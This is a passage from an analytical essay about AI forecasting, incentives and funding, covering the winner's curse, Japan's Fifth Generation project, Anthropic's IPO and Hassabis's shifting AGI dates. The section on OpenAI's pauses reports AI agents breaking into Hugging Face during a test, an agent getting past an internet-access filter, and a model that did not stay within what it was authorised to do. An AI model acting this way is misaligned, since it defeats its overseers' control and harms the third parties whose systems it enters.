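Taylor also discussed financial incentives, writing that optimistic founders raise more money than cautious ones. Her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away and whose Human Brain Project later received €1.3 billion from the European Union. She thought fear of rivals also attracts funding, and compared warnings about Japan's Fifth Generation project with the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. She heard a similar argument from people worried about AI risk, who said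 they must build AGI first because others would build it carelessly, and that they must discuss their strategy in private. She wrote that people who exaggerate such threats gain resources but get worse at noticing real threats.

After Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s, AI researchers shunned him. He recalled that colleagues in the field were afraid to have lunch with him in public. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him anyway.

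Her modern example was Gary Marcus. In 2018 he shared an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said researchers needed to extend the method to reasoning and to learning about causes. Marcus added that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, replied that saying something louder was not the same as saying it first, and asked what solutions Marcus had to offer. Someone else told Marcus to make his case at the field's conferences instead of in magazines.

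Taylor argued that if critics may speak only when they have a better method, every critic who is heard gives people a new reason to think that AI is coming soon. Under that rule, nobody can simply say that the current method won't produce AI.

A critic can show that an approach will fail without proposing another, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will fall down without designing a new one. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, once challenged Gary Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". He then conceded that a critic needs no alternative, but maintained that only someone who proposes a solution can get credit for one. Someone judging a forecast date does not need an alternative either, although a laboratory deciding what to build next does.

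### What the essay got wrong

Lipton joined the discussion to say that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He said he was not defending early dates for AGI and was considerably more sceptical of them than Marcus, who in Lipton's view liked to speak optimistically about AGI in the fairly near future and about being close to progress on it. Taylor apologised and added a note to the essay.

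This makes her example much weaker. Lipton and Marcus were arguing largely about who deserved credit for noticing the limits of deep learning, and both thought the limits were real. One participant pointed out that researchers had attacked Dreyfus and Marcus for almost opposite reasons. They attacked Dreyfus because they thought AGI was near, and Marcus because they thought he was wrong to say that anyone serious believed it was near. Someone replied, fairly, that some people clearly did believe it.

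Taylor also described Dreyfus as saying only that the methods of his day were insufficient. Dreyfus had made the broader claim that digital computers could not do certain kinds of human thinking at all, so his opponents had more to object to than she suggested.

Scott Alexander objected that Taylor was using the word "scam" for people who honestly report conclusions they reached through unconscious bias. He said that if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everyone else, she would have a right to be offended. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he was consciously lying.

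Her answer isn't quite right. Madoff's investors lost their money whatever he believed, but a reader deciding whether to trust a forecaster needs to know if the forecaster is lying or mistaken, because a mistaken forecaster may respond to evidence. She also confused lies with mistakes when she called the missile gap a lie by the US Air Force. A reader noticed that the source she linked to described failed intelligence and political manipulation.

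Alexander also objected that anyone can allege bias on either side. He agreed that business leaders were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who forecast early dates worked for nonprofits. He added that a foolish argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities also gain when a new technology seems dangerous, because people then come to them for advice.

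Other participants described incentives to predict that AGI would arrive late. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared another, and a late date looked more respectable. They could also get most of the funding without causing alarm by saying that AGI was far off but narrow AI would be hugely useful.

Many leading researchers said publicly at the time that AGI was far off. A VentureBeat headline in December 2018 attributed to Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis the view that AGI was "nowhere close to being a reality", though Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029. LeCun kept telling audiences that researchers were very far from building truly intelligent machines, and that a program's victory at Go did nothing to put intelligent robots on the streets. These statements count against the idea that the field was protecting a claim that AGI was imminent.

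Taylor also had evidence from a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She did not argue that the executives' bias made the opposite view right, and she said she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Her case therefore depended on a technical judgement that she didn't defend in the essay. In a separate draft, she put a 99% probability on training a human-level AI taking more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as the program AlphaZero had needed games of Go. A critic put the probability nearer 50% and noted that she had described her estimate in the draft as mostly guesswork.

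Events since then have gone against the sceptics in that discussion. One contributor wrote in 2019 that a collapse in public opinion and research funding was inevitable. Six years later a participant admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. This person wrote that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating AI, even if "AGI" was the wrong name for what was coming. Another reader said that the people Taylor thought deluded now looked very accurate. That judgement is premature, because the ten-year period in the executives' forecast doesn't end until 2029.

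Taylor's point about secrecy has held up better than the rest of her argument, although secrecy has a reasonable defence. Someone who believes that two existing techniques would together produce AGI might speed it up by saying so. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities, say how much these depend on reasons they won't share, and publish the remaining reasons. This would take little effort and would at least show outsiders how much they were taking on trust, but few people do it. One reader agreed with Taylor about the incentives, but in the same comment gave early AGI a significant probability and declined to explain why because the reasons were too complicated.

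### When AI does what sceptics ruled out

A claim that AI *cannot* do something is a very narrow forecast, because one success refutes it, but sceptics can fall back on a weaker claim. Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, twenty years later. Adding "still" changes the claim from what is impossible to what has not happened yet, which is far easier to defend.

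Much of the 2019 argument assumed that deep learning could not reason. Developers have since trained language models to reason at length, and OpenAI says that its systems have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Marcus could fairly reply that developers extended deep learning, as he had asked, for instance by letting models write and run programs. But that would make "deep learning cannot reason" as hard to score as "AGI 2027", because its defender can decide afterwards what counts as deep learning or reasoning.

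A sceptic writing in April 2025 did better by giving a date, predicting that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. One reason given was that AI was not improving faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A commenter pointed out that METR's measure of AI progress was doubling about four times as often. The sceptic admitted not having thought the comparison through and replaced it with the statement that progress did not seem very fast. The sceptic rightly recorded this change in a dated footnote but left the forecast as it was. If the comparison had supported the forecast at all, losing it should have made the sceptic slightly less confident.

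The same writer relied on ARC-AGI and its successor ARC-AGI-2, sets of puzzles that most people find easy. At the time, the best models scored under 5% on the newer set. The writer said in advance that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, which is reasonable, since solving easy puzzles is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A high score must still be some evidence, though. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first set.

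The same arithmetic applies to sceptics as to forecasters whose dates have passed. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50% probability that the current paradigm is close to its limit. If it is, a model has a 20% chance of passing any given new test within a year, and if it isn't, the chance is 60%. After models pass three such tests, the probability that the paradigm is close to its limit should fall to 1 in 28. Real tests are not independent, because one new model often passes several at once, so the probability should fall by less. But a sceptic who moves on to a harder test with the same confidence as before makes the same mistake as a forecaster who responds to each missed date by predicting transformative AI within another ten years.

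Some sceptics criticise the measurements instead. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it misguided to predict AI's future abilities from METR's time horizon graph. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, found so many compounding errors in the graph that he thought nobody could draw meaningful conclusions from it. Such criticisms can be valid without a rival graph, and METR has acknowledged several weaknesses in its measurements. But if the graph is meaningless, sceptics cannot cite it as evidence of a slowdown when it flattens, and its faults are not evidence for any particular later date.

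In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews warned in Vox that speculative worries about AI were distracting the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He adds that the people he criticised did not share a single forecast, only a willingness to consider that AI might become enormously important. His admission therefore supports taking that possibility seriously, but it is not evidence for any of the dates they predicted.

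### Honest revision and evasion

Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, so a moved date is not suspicious in itself. To judge the change, an outsider needs to see the old forecast, compare it with the new one on the same milestone and measure, and find out what caused the change. The outsider also needs to know whether contrary evidence would have moved the date the other way. Musk's change from 2020 to 2021 leaves the old date visible but gives no reason to trust the new one.

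The AI Futures Project does well by this standard, with some lapses. When it graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but it judged that a worse indicator. By July 2026 it had more data, and it added a note at the top of the grading post revising the pace to about 75%. It has also moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its worst lapse was to leave the old medians so hard to find that four newspapers could misread the change. The reduced horizon requirement was also a personal judgement that nobody outside the project could check.

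In November 2026 the group moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher earlier again, from the end of 2028 or later to 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development. If 2027 ends without such a system, the forecasters will be tempted to excuse the miss by calling any slowdown substantial, and their critics will be tempted to reject that excuse however large the slowdown was. The forecasters could settle this in advance by stating how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

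## How early dates attract money and serve as signals

A funder choosing between research teams will often favour the one that expects to finish first. That team's predicted date will usually be too early, even if every team is honest.

### Picking the earliest date

Suppose a task will take 20 years whoever does it, and ten teams each estimate how long they need. Their estimates are unbiased, so over many such tasks they average 20 years. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years, which puts about two thirds of the estimates between 15 and 25. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, so the earliest estimate averages

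20 − 1.54 × 5 = 12.3 years.

A funder who backs this team should expect it to finish almost eight years late. The more teams compete, the larger the error becomes:

| Number of teams | Average of the earliest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years |
| 2 | 17.2 years |
| 5 | 14.2 years |
| 10 | 12.3 years |
| 50 | 8.8 years |
| 100 | 7.5 years |

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

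Real teams read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. If half the variance in the ten teams' errors is common to all of them, the earliest estimate averages 14.6 years. Some teams may also be faster than others. If half the variance in the estimates reflects true differences in speed, the team that promises 12.3 years is still a good choice, but it will take about 16 years on average, nearly four more than it promised.

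If the funder averaged all ten estimates, the result would typically be wrong by only a year or two. But a team that expects to need 25 years may never apply, and then the funder can average only the early estimates.

Now suppose the teams know how the funder chooses, and each cuts its estimate by a fifth. The earliest estimate then averages 9.8 years. A funder who learns of the habit can correct for it by dividing every estimate by 0.8, but this turns an honest estimate of 20 years into 25, so an honest team has to exaggerate as well to be understood correctly.

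### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in July 2009 that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two winners of a competition for research programmes worth up to about €1 billion each.

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and the way Markram's team ran it. The next year the project dissolved the small executive committee through which he had led it. That same year his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain. A human brain has around 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

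The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, though it produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing service for neuroscientists. It cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid about €406 million. The €1.3 billion in Taylor's essay was therefore closer to the planned budget than to the amount spent.

The Commission's reviewers judged a much broader programme that included medicine and computer design, so nobody can say how much the ten-year promise contributed to the award. But the promise made Markram's work famous, and the project had received most of its funding by the time the promised date passed in 2019.

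### Japan's Fifth Generation

Markram gained from his own early date. In the 1980s American researchers gained from somebody else's.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in April 1982 and gave it ten years. A new institute in Tokyo, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, was to build computers for reasoning. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated circuits. The fifth would differ in function, drawing conclusions from stored knowledge.

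Fuchi's group based the machines on logic programming. A programmer gives the computer facts, such as "Aiko is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Chie's father", and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". To find Chie's grandparents, the computer looks for facts that satisfy the rule, and finds Chie's parent, Ben, and then Ben's parent, Aiko. Each step is a logical inference. Often several facts or rules might apply, and separate processors can follow them at the same time, so the project's engineers planned to use many processors in parallel. They aimed for 100 million to a billion inferences a second, when existing machines could do 100,000 at most.

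In June 1992, as the project closed, the *New York Times* reported that Japan had spent more than $400 million on it and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The engineers had built working prototypes that used up to 1,000 processors in parallel, and an operating system and programming language for them. Experts told the newspaper that some of this was technically impressive. But the machines were not intelligent in any general sense, and Japan's computer companies did not want the technology.

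One reason was that ordinary computers, which many more firms were improving, had become fast and cheap. Another was the programming language. To make logic programs run well on many processors, the engineers gave up the automatic search through alternatives that had made logic programming attractive for AI, so programmers had to write that search themselves. More speed would not have solved the larger difficulty, which was that someone still had to supply the facts and rules, as with expert systems.

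Abroad, the project had an effect almost at once. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983, warning that Japan might take over the computer industry and calling for an American national effort. Feigenbaum had also co-founded a company that sold expert systems. Three large programmes followed or grew with the alarm:

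- **MCC**, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, was a consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, that pooled long-term research. Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make such joint research safer for companies.
- **Strategic Computing** was a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which began in 1983. It promised a vehicle that would drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.
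- **Alvey** was a British programme of about £350 million, with some £200 million from the government and the rest from industry.

Strategic Computing failed to deliver the machines it had promised, but it paid for early parallel computers and for research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, puts spending on the programme at a billion dollars and says that everyone now regards it as a failure, which is too strong given those results. The Alvey programme built links between British universities and companies but did not make the industry noticeably more competitive.

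According to the *New York Times*, some American computer scientists said privately in 1992 that colleagues had perhaps overstated the scope and threat of the Japanese project to get more research money from the US government. The evidence is thin, since the scientists were anonymous and spoke about other people's motives, but it fits the incentives. American researchers could repeat Japan's most ambitious aims without having to defend them as a forecast. They could say their warning had been right if Japan succeeded, or that the American effort had perhaps kept the United States ahead if Japan failed.

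At the closing conference, Fuchi said that critics had first called the project reckless and now complained that it had missed its grand goals, which outsiders had exaggerated to begin with. He had a point, because once work began the institute concentrated on the machine and its language. But outsiders hadn't invented all of the goals, since a Japanese committee's 1981 planning report had listed applications such as machine translation with 90% accuracy. The ambitious version of the plan helped the project get attention in Japan and then helped foreign researchers get money. By 1992 critics were judging the project against that version, which it had failed to achieve.

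AI Now compares the 1980s programmes with the present. It argues that in both periods the promised advances depended on more computing power and data, and that fear of a foreign rival helped to fund them. The comparison is stronger on rivalry than on computing power and data. More computing power could not make hand-written rules work, whereas language models have improved a great deal with it, so the failure of the 1980s programmes is weak evidence about whether today's method will succeed.

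### What Anthropic's investors bought

Private investors now do most of the AI funding that governments did in the 1980s, and on a far larger scale. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and a few existing holders had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, had set the previous record in June.

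The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The first trades valued it at around $2 trillion, although the wider rally in AI shares had been slowing (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares then slipped to close at just over $97, still 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes stood at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Before 2026, no company had joined a US exchange at a valuation above $1 trillion. In June, Axios reported that three might do so in 2026, and that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

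Most of this money is for data centres. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has signed up for purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of them for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of the contracts, under which Anthropic would pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029.

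Anthropic (2026) filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October. In it, Anthropic predicts that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy and have a greater impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet, as KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports. This is a forecast of transformative AI in the full sense, but its only indication of timing is the word "rapidly". Another passage comes closer to giving a date for AGI. It describes AI that exceeds the best human experts in cognitive ability, can use any software a remote worker would use and can act in the physical world through laboratory equipment and robots. Anthropic expects such AI to "become widely available within a few years", according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*.

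Earlier investors sometimes wrote AGI into their contracts. AI Now cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as reached when OpenAI's AI could generate $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a predicted date for AGI is a profit forecast, and AI that earned enough from advertising might qualify.

### How much of the price needs AGI

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

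A rough calculation shows what a $1.5 trillion valuation asks of such a company. Suppose investors will pay 25 times a year's profit for a mature technology company, and that a quarter of its revenue is profit. Anthropic would then need $60 billion in annual profit on $240 billion of revenue, about three and a half times its present rate. Several technology companies already earn more than $60 billion a year, and none of them needed AGI to do it. Third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's. At 47% a quarter, Anthropic would reach $240 billion within a year, and at 47% a *year* it would take a little over three. (Shareholders also want a return for waiting, so the true requirement is somewhat higher.)

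The profit margin is the weakest part of this calculation. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The much larger net loss that headlines reported, $104 billion over nine months, comes mostly from a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Growth has also slowed. The published figures imply that revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, before the 47% rise in the third.

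The spending commitments require more growth than the valuation does. They equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can make the early payments even if growth stops. It needs growth to make the later ones. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would average about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current annual revenue.

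So revenue explains a large part of the investment without AGI, provided that revenue keeps growing fast for a few years and customers eventually pay well above the cost of the computing. Anthropic's plan relies on something closer to AGI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI develops better AI. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who doubts that anyone will close the loop could still buy the shares, since the rivals would then fail at it too.

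### The bubble argument and the reply

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post written in late 2025 for members of the effective altruism movement, argues that the investment is a bubble. It says that generative AI was not making a profit, that companies could find little practical use for it, and that optimism about its abilities rested on artificial benchmarks. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times the total training computation if it had to come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models. The post argues that the optimism behind forecasts of imminent AGI was also driving the investment, so a crash would be a strong sign that the optimism was mistaken.

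A commenter replied that high valuations don't require AGI, because better models could be worth an enormous amount even if they only made office workers much more productive. The post's author agreed that the market was not pricing in AGI. The author had looked for it in every available analyst report and instead found forecasts of better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer support.

This concession damages the original argument. If investors are paying for customer support, a crash would show only that they had overpaid for it. The author replied that if AI couldn't even do office work profitably, AGI would be a long way off, though commercial success would prove little. Similarly, a computer that can't play competent chess is clearly nowhere near AGI, but playing well doesn't show that a computer is close.

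That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because crashes have other causes. Companies can build too many data centres even for a product that customers want, or compete until nobody makes money from it. Shareholders lost fortunes on internet companies after 2000, even though people used the internet more every year.

The post's claims about revenue have held up poorly. Anthropic took in 13 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, most of it after the post appeared. The concern about profit has held up better, given the operating loss in the third quarter. One investor Moran quotes thinks the market is moving on from spending on computing "at any cost" and will now judge companies by what they achieve with it.

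AI Now makes a related claim about motives, that talk of AGI arriving soon keeps money flowing into the largest companies. It exaggerates when it says these companies constantly place AGI months or weeks away, since their dates have usually been years away. It may be right that such talk brings in money, but like Taylor's argument about incentives, that doesn't show the dates are wrong.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

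Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when a colleague says that the lift is broken. It becomes less useful the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, and a company that wants investment has very different interests from an investor.

A *costly signal* is an act that costs more for someone who doubts a claim than for someone who believes it. Suppose a company says AI will improve quickly, and being believed is worth $1 billion to it. It can support the claim by leasing a data centre for ten years. If it does expect quick progress, it thinks most of the rent will come back as income, leaving a net cost of $0.5 billion. If it privately expects progress to stall, it expects a net cost of $2 billion. The company gains from signing the lease only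 if it believes its own claim, so others can infer its belief from the lease.

An expensive action can be much stronger evidence of what a chief executive believes than a public statement. Suppose an observer thinks a chief executive is equally likely to believe or not believe that AGI is near. If 90% of believers and 80% of doubters would say publicly that it is near, hearing the statement raises the observer's probability that the executive is a believer from 50% to 53%. If 40% of believers and 5% of doubters would take some expensive step, seeing that step raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

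Even a perfect signal shows only what its sender believes. The Japanese government's spending on the Fifth Generation computer project was good evidence that officials believed in it, but not that the machines would reason.

Anthropic's computing contracts are costly in this sense and suggest that its managers expect demand to grow very fast. They are weaker evidence that the managers expect AGI, because rapid growth in ordinary business would also justify them. And if the forecast is wrong, shareholders and lenders will bear most of the loss.

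AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Their purchase may reflect the confidence of people who know the technology, but these companies also sell chips or computing to the AI industry, and a supplier can recover part of such an investment through the orders it helps to pay for.

Insiders' sales of their own shares are a cleaner test, since someone who thought the price was inflated would naturally sell. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering were new, so existing holders sold only about 24 million, a tiny part of what they owned. But the terms of the offering bar most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days and the founders for up to a year, so their restraint so far was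 largely compulsory, and their sales after the restrictions end will be better evidence.

### Hassabis's dates

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away. He said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," but over two years his dates have moved both earlier and later.

| When he spoke | His estimate | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
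| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Late May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The first estimate comes from an interview in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), and the second from Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared the January and May 2026 estimates and sided with the January one. Coverage that begins with December 2025 makes the date appear to be moving closer quickly. With January 2025 included, the early end of Hassabis's range has returned to 2028, and the late end is one year earlier than it was then.

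He has consistently held to a strict definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the kind of creativity that produced general relativity. In January 2026 he objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term". He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what physicists knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. This test gives his forecast a checkable milestone, which most executives' forecasts lack.

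In May, Hassabis said that he had chosen his words to make governments, economists and the public feel more urgency about preparing for AGI. He was referring to his closing statement at Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a period of extremely rapid change driven by AI. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he called some of his terms "a little bit provocative". The admission was not about his October forecast, but Tom's Guide mentions it in its article on that forecast, so a hasty reader might conclude that he shortened the date for effect.

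Hassabis gave another account of the phrase within hours of using it. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues had debated the line and that he wanted to be "authentic" about his view of AGI. Both accounts can be true, since a person may sincerely believe something and still choose the phrase that will alarm people most. Listeners have reason to discount his wording, but less reason to discount his dates, which he presented as his actual estimate.

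Several parties gain if people believe Demis Hassabis's forecast of AI with human capabilities in two to three years. Google is raising money for AI. Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion this year from Alphabet and others, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Since August he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman. He no longer manages DeepMind day to day, which may slightly weaken his reasons to promote its products.

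Hassabis also wants a US standards body, which he proposed in July. Industry would largely pay for it, under federal oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. In October he added that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports. An early date makes such a body seem urgent, and large developers would probably prefer one they help to fund. But his plan exempts start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier, so it isn't simply a way to burden small competitors.

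If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, Hassabis will lose little besides some reputation, and he has plenty of reasons to want people to believe him. His October forecast is therefore a fairly weak signal, even though he knows the systems well.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei asks AI developers around the world to slow down. He argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. A year or two would matter that much only if those levels were close, so his request implies a forecast that models will reach them soon.

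How much Anthropic gives up by calling for its own industry to slow down depends on what it has promised to do alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will take the remaining steps only if the whole industry does. On that reading, Anthropic gives up very little if the others never agree, even though its call looks like a sacrifice. METR's November measurements put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with no sign of a slowdown.

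Anthropic would have sent a much stronger signal by slowing down on its own. Its contract with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, and Anthropic would have to pay that whether or not it trained new models, although it could use the machines to serve customers.

Anthropic could gain from the essay in several ways. Axios described the company in June as the leader of the AI race, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might preserve that lead. A warning that a product is nearly too powerful is also good advertising. Ten weeks after the essay, Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had planned to ask. On 17 October, nine days before the company published its prospectus, co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting to expect significant, rapid change. In the speech, published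 in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he acknowledged that he both narrates events in AI and helps cause them.

None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, since people who believe that their product is dangerous would say much the same. An agreement to slow down would also threaten a business plan built on closing the loop, but the essay puts little at risk if other companies ignore it. It is therefore better evidence of what Amodei believes if he expected them to agree.

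On listing day he went further and promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, despite any business or political pressure. This promise doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But it doesn't specify what test a model must pass or who decides, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

The prospectus also contains warnings, including one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An article on the website The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked unusually little by making such warnings until it put them in a document for which it is legally liable. The argument has some merit, but companies also list risks to protect themselves. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that sprawling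 lists are common. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety, which would mean the company sounded more alarmed to the public than to the people buying its shares.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work without waiting for its rivals. In July 2026 hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set up. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

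On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever those models had access to tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised.

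A pause delays products and leaves expensive staff and machines partly idle. Suppose stopping costs *D*, carrying on has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that would cost the company *L*, and looking careful is worth *B*. Stopping pays if

*p* × *L* + *B* > *D*.

Suppose stopping would cost a company $2 billion (*D*) and a disaster would cost it $50 billion (*L*). If it gets no credit for caution, it will stop only if it puts the risk above 4%. If looking careful is worth $1.5 billion, it will stop at anything above 1%. To infer OpenAI's private estimate of the danger from a decision to stop, an outsider therefore has to know how much the company gains from seeming safe.

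OpenAI probably gains a good deal from a visible pause. Officials and customers had just learned that its agents had attacked another company, and pausing might head off lawsuits, lost contracts or stricter rules. But Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, so OpenAI was giving up time when it had an advantage. Sam Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" amid the concerns about safety, though volatile markets were another reason to wait. Anthropic went on to raise $81.3 billion.

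The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's managers thought they could not fully control their newest agents. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because even someone who expected it in 2050 would switch off agents that were breaking into other companies' computers.

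## What technical staff know and why they may not say it

Technical staff, the people who build and test AI systems, often have evidence from watching these systems work months before anyone else does, and some of it would change a public forecast. For example, the researchers who tested OpenAI's newest agents had watched them work, while outsiders had to guess from OpenAI's pauses what the company knew.

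### What staff see first

Technical staff know about the failed training runs as well as the successful ones their company announces, so they can tell whether a success took one attempt or twenty. They also see new models before release. According to The Indian Express, METR found that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased when METR reported in November.

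Staff also know how much preparation went into a demonstration. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself and said in a caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Reuters reported his testimony the following January. Tesla's engineers had known these details for six years, while Elon Musk kept forecasting full autonomy.

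The repair work that AI output needs is also easier for technical staff to see than for customers. A customer who watches an AI write a program in ten minutes doesn't see the colleague who checks it the next day. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites monitoring data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

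### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), he argues that people do not simply trust a technology more the closer they are to it. His curve plots uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the technology or the measurements, because they know which judgements went into each number. It drops to a trough among managers and users who rely on the numbers without having produced them. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or support a rival technology.

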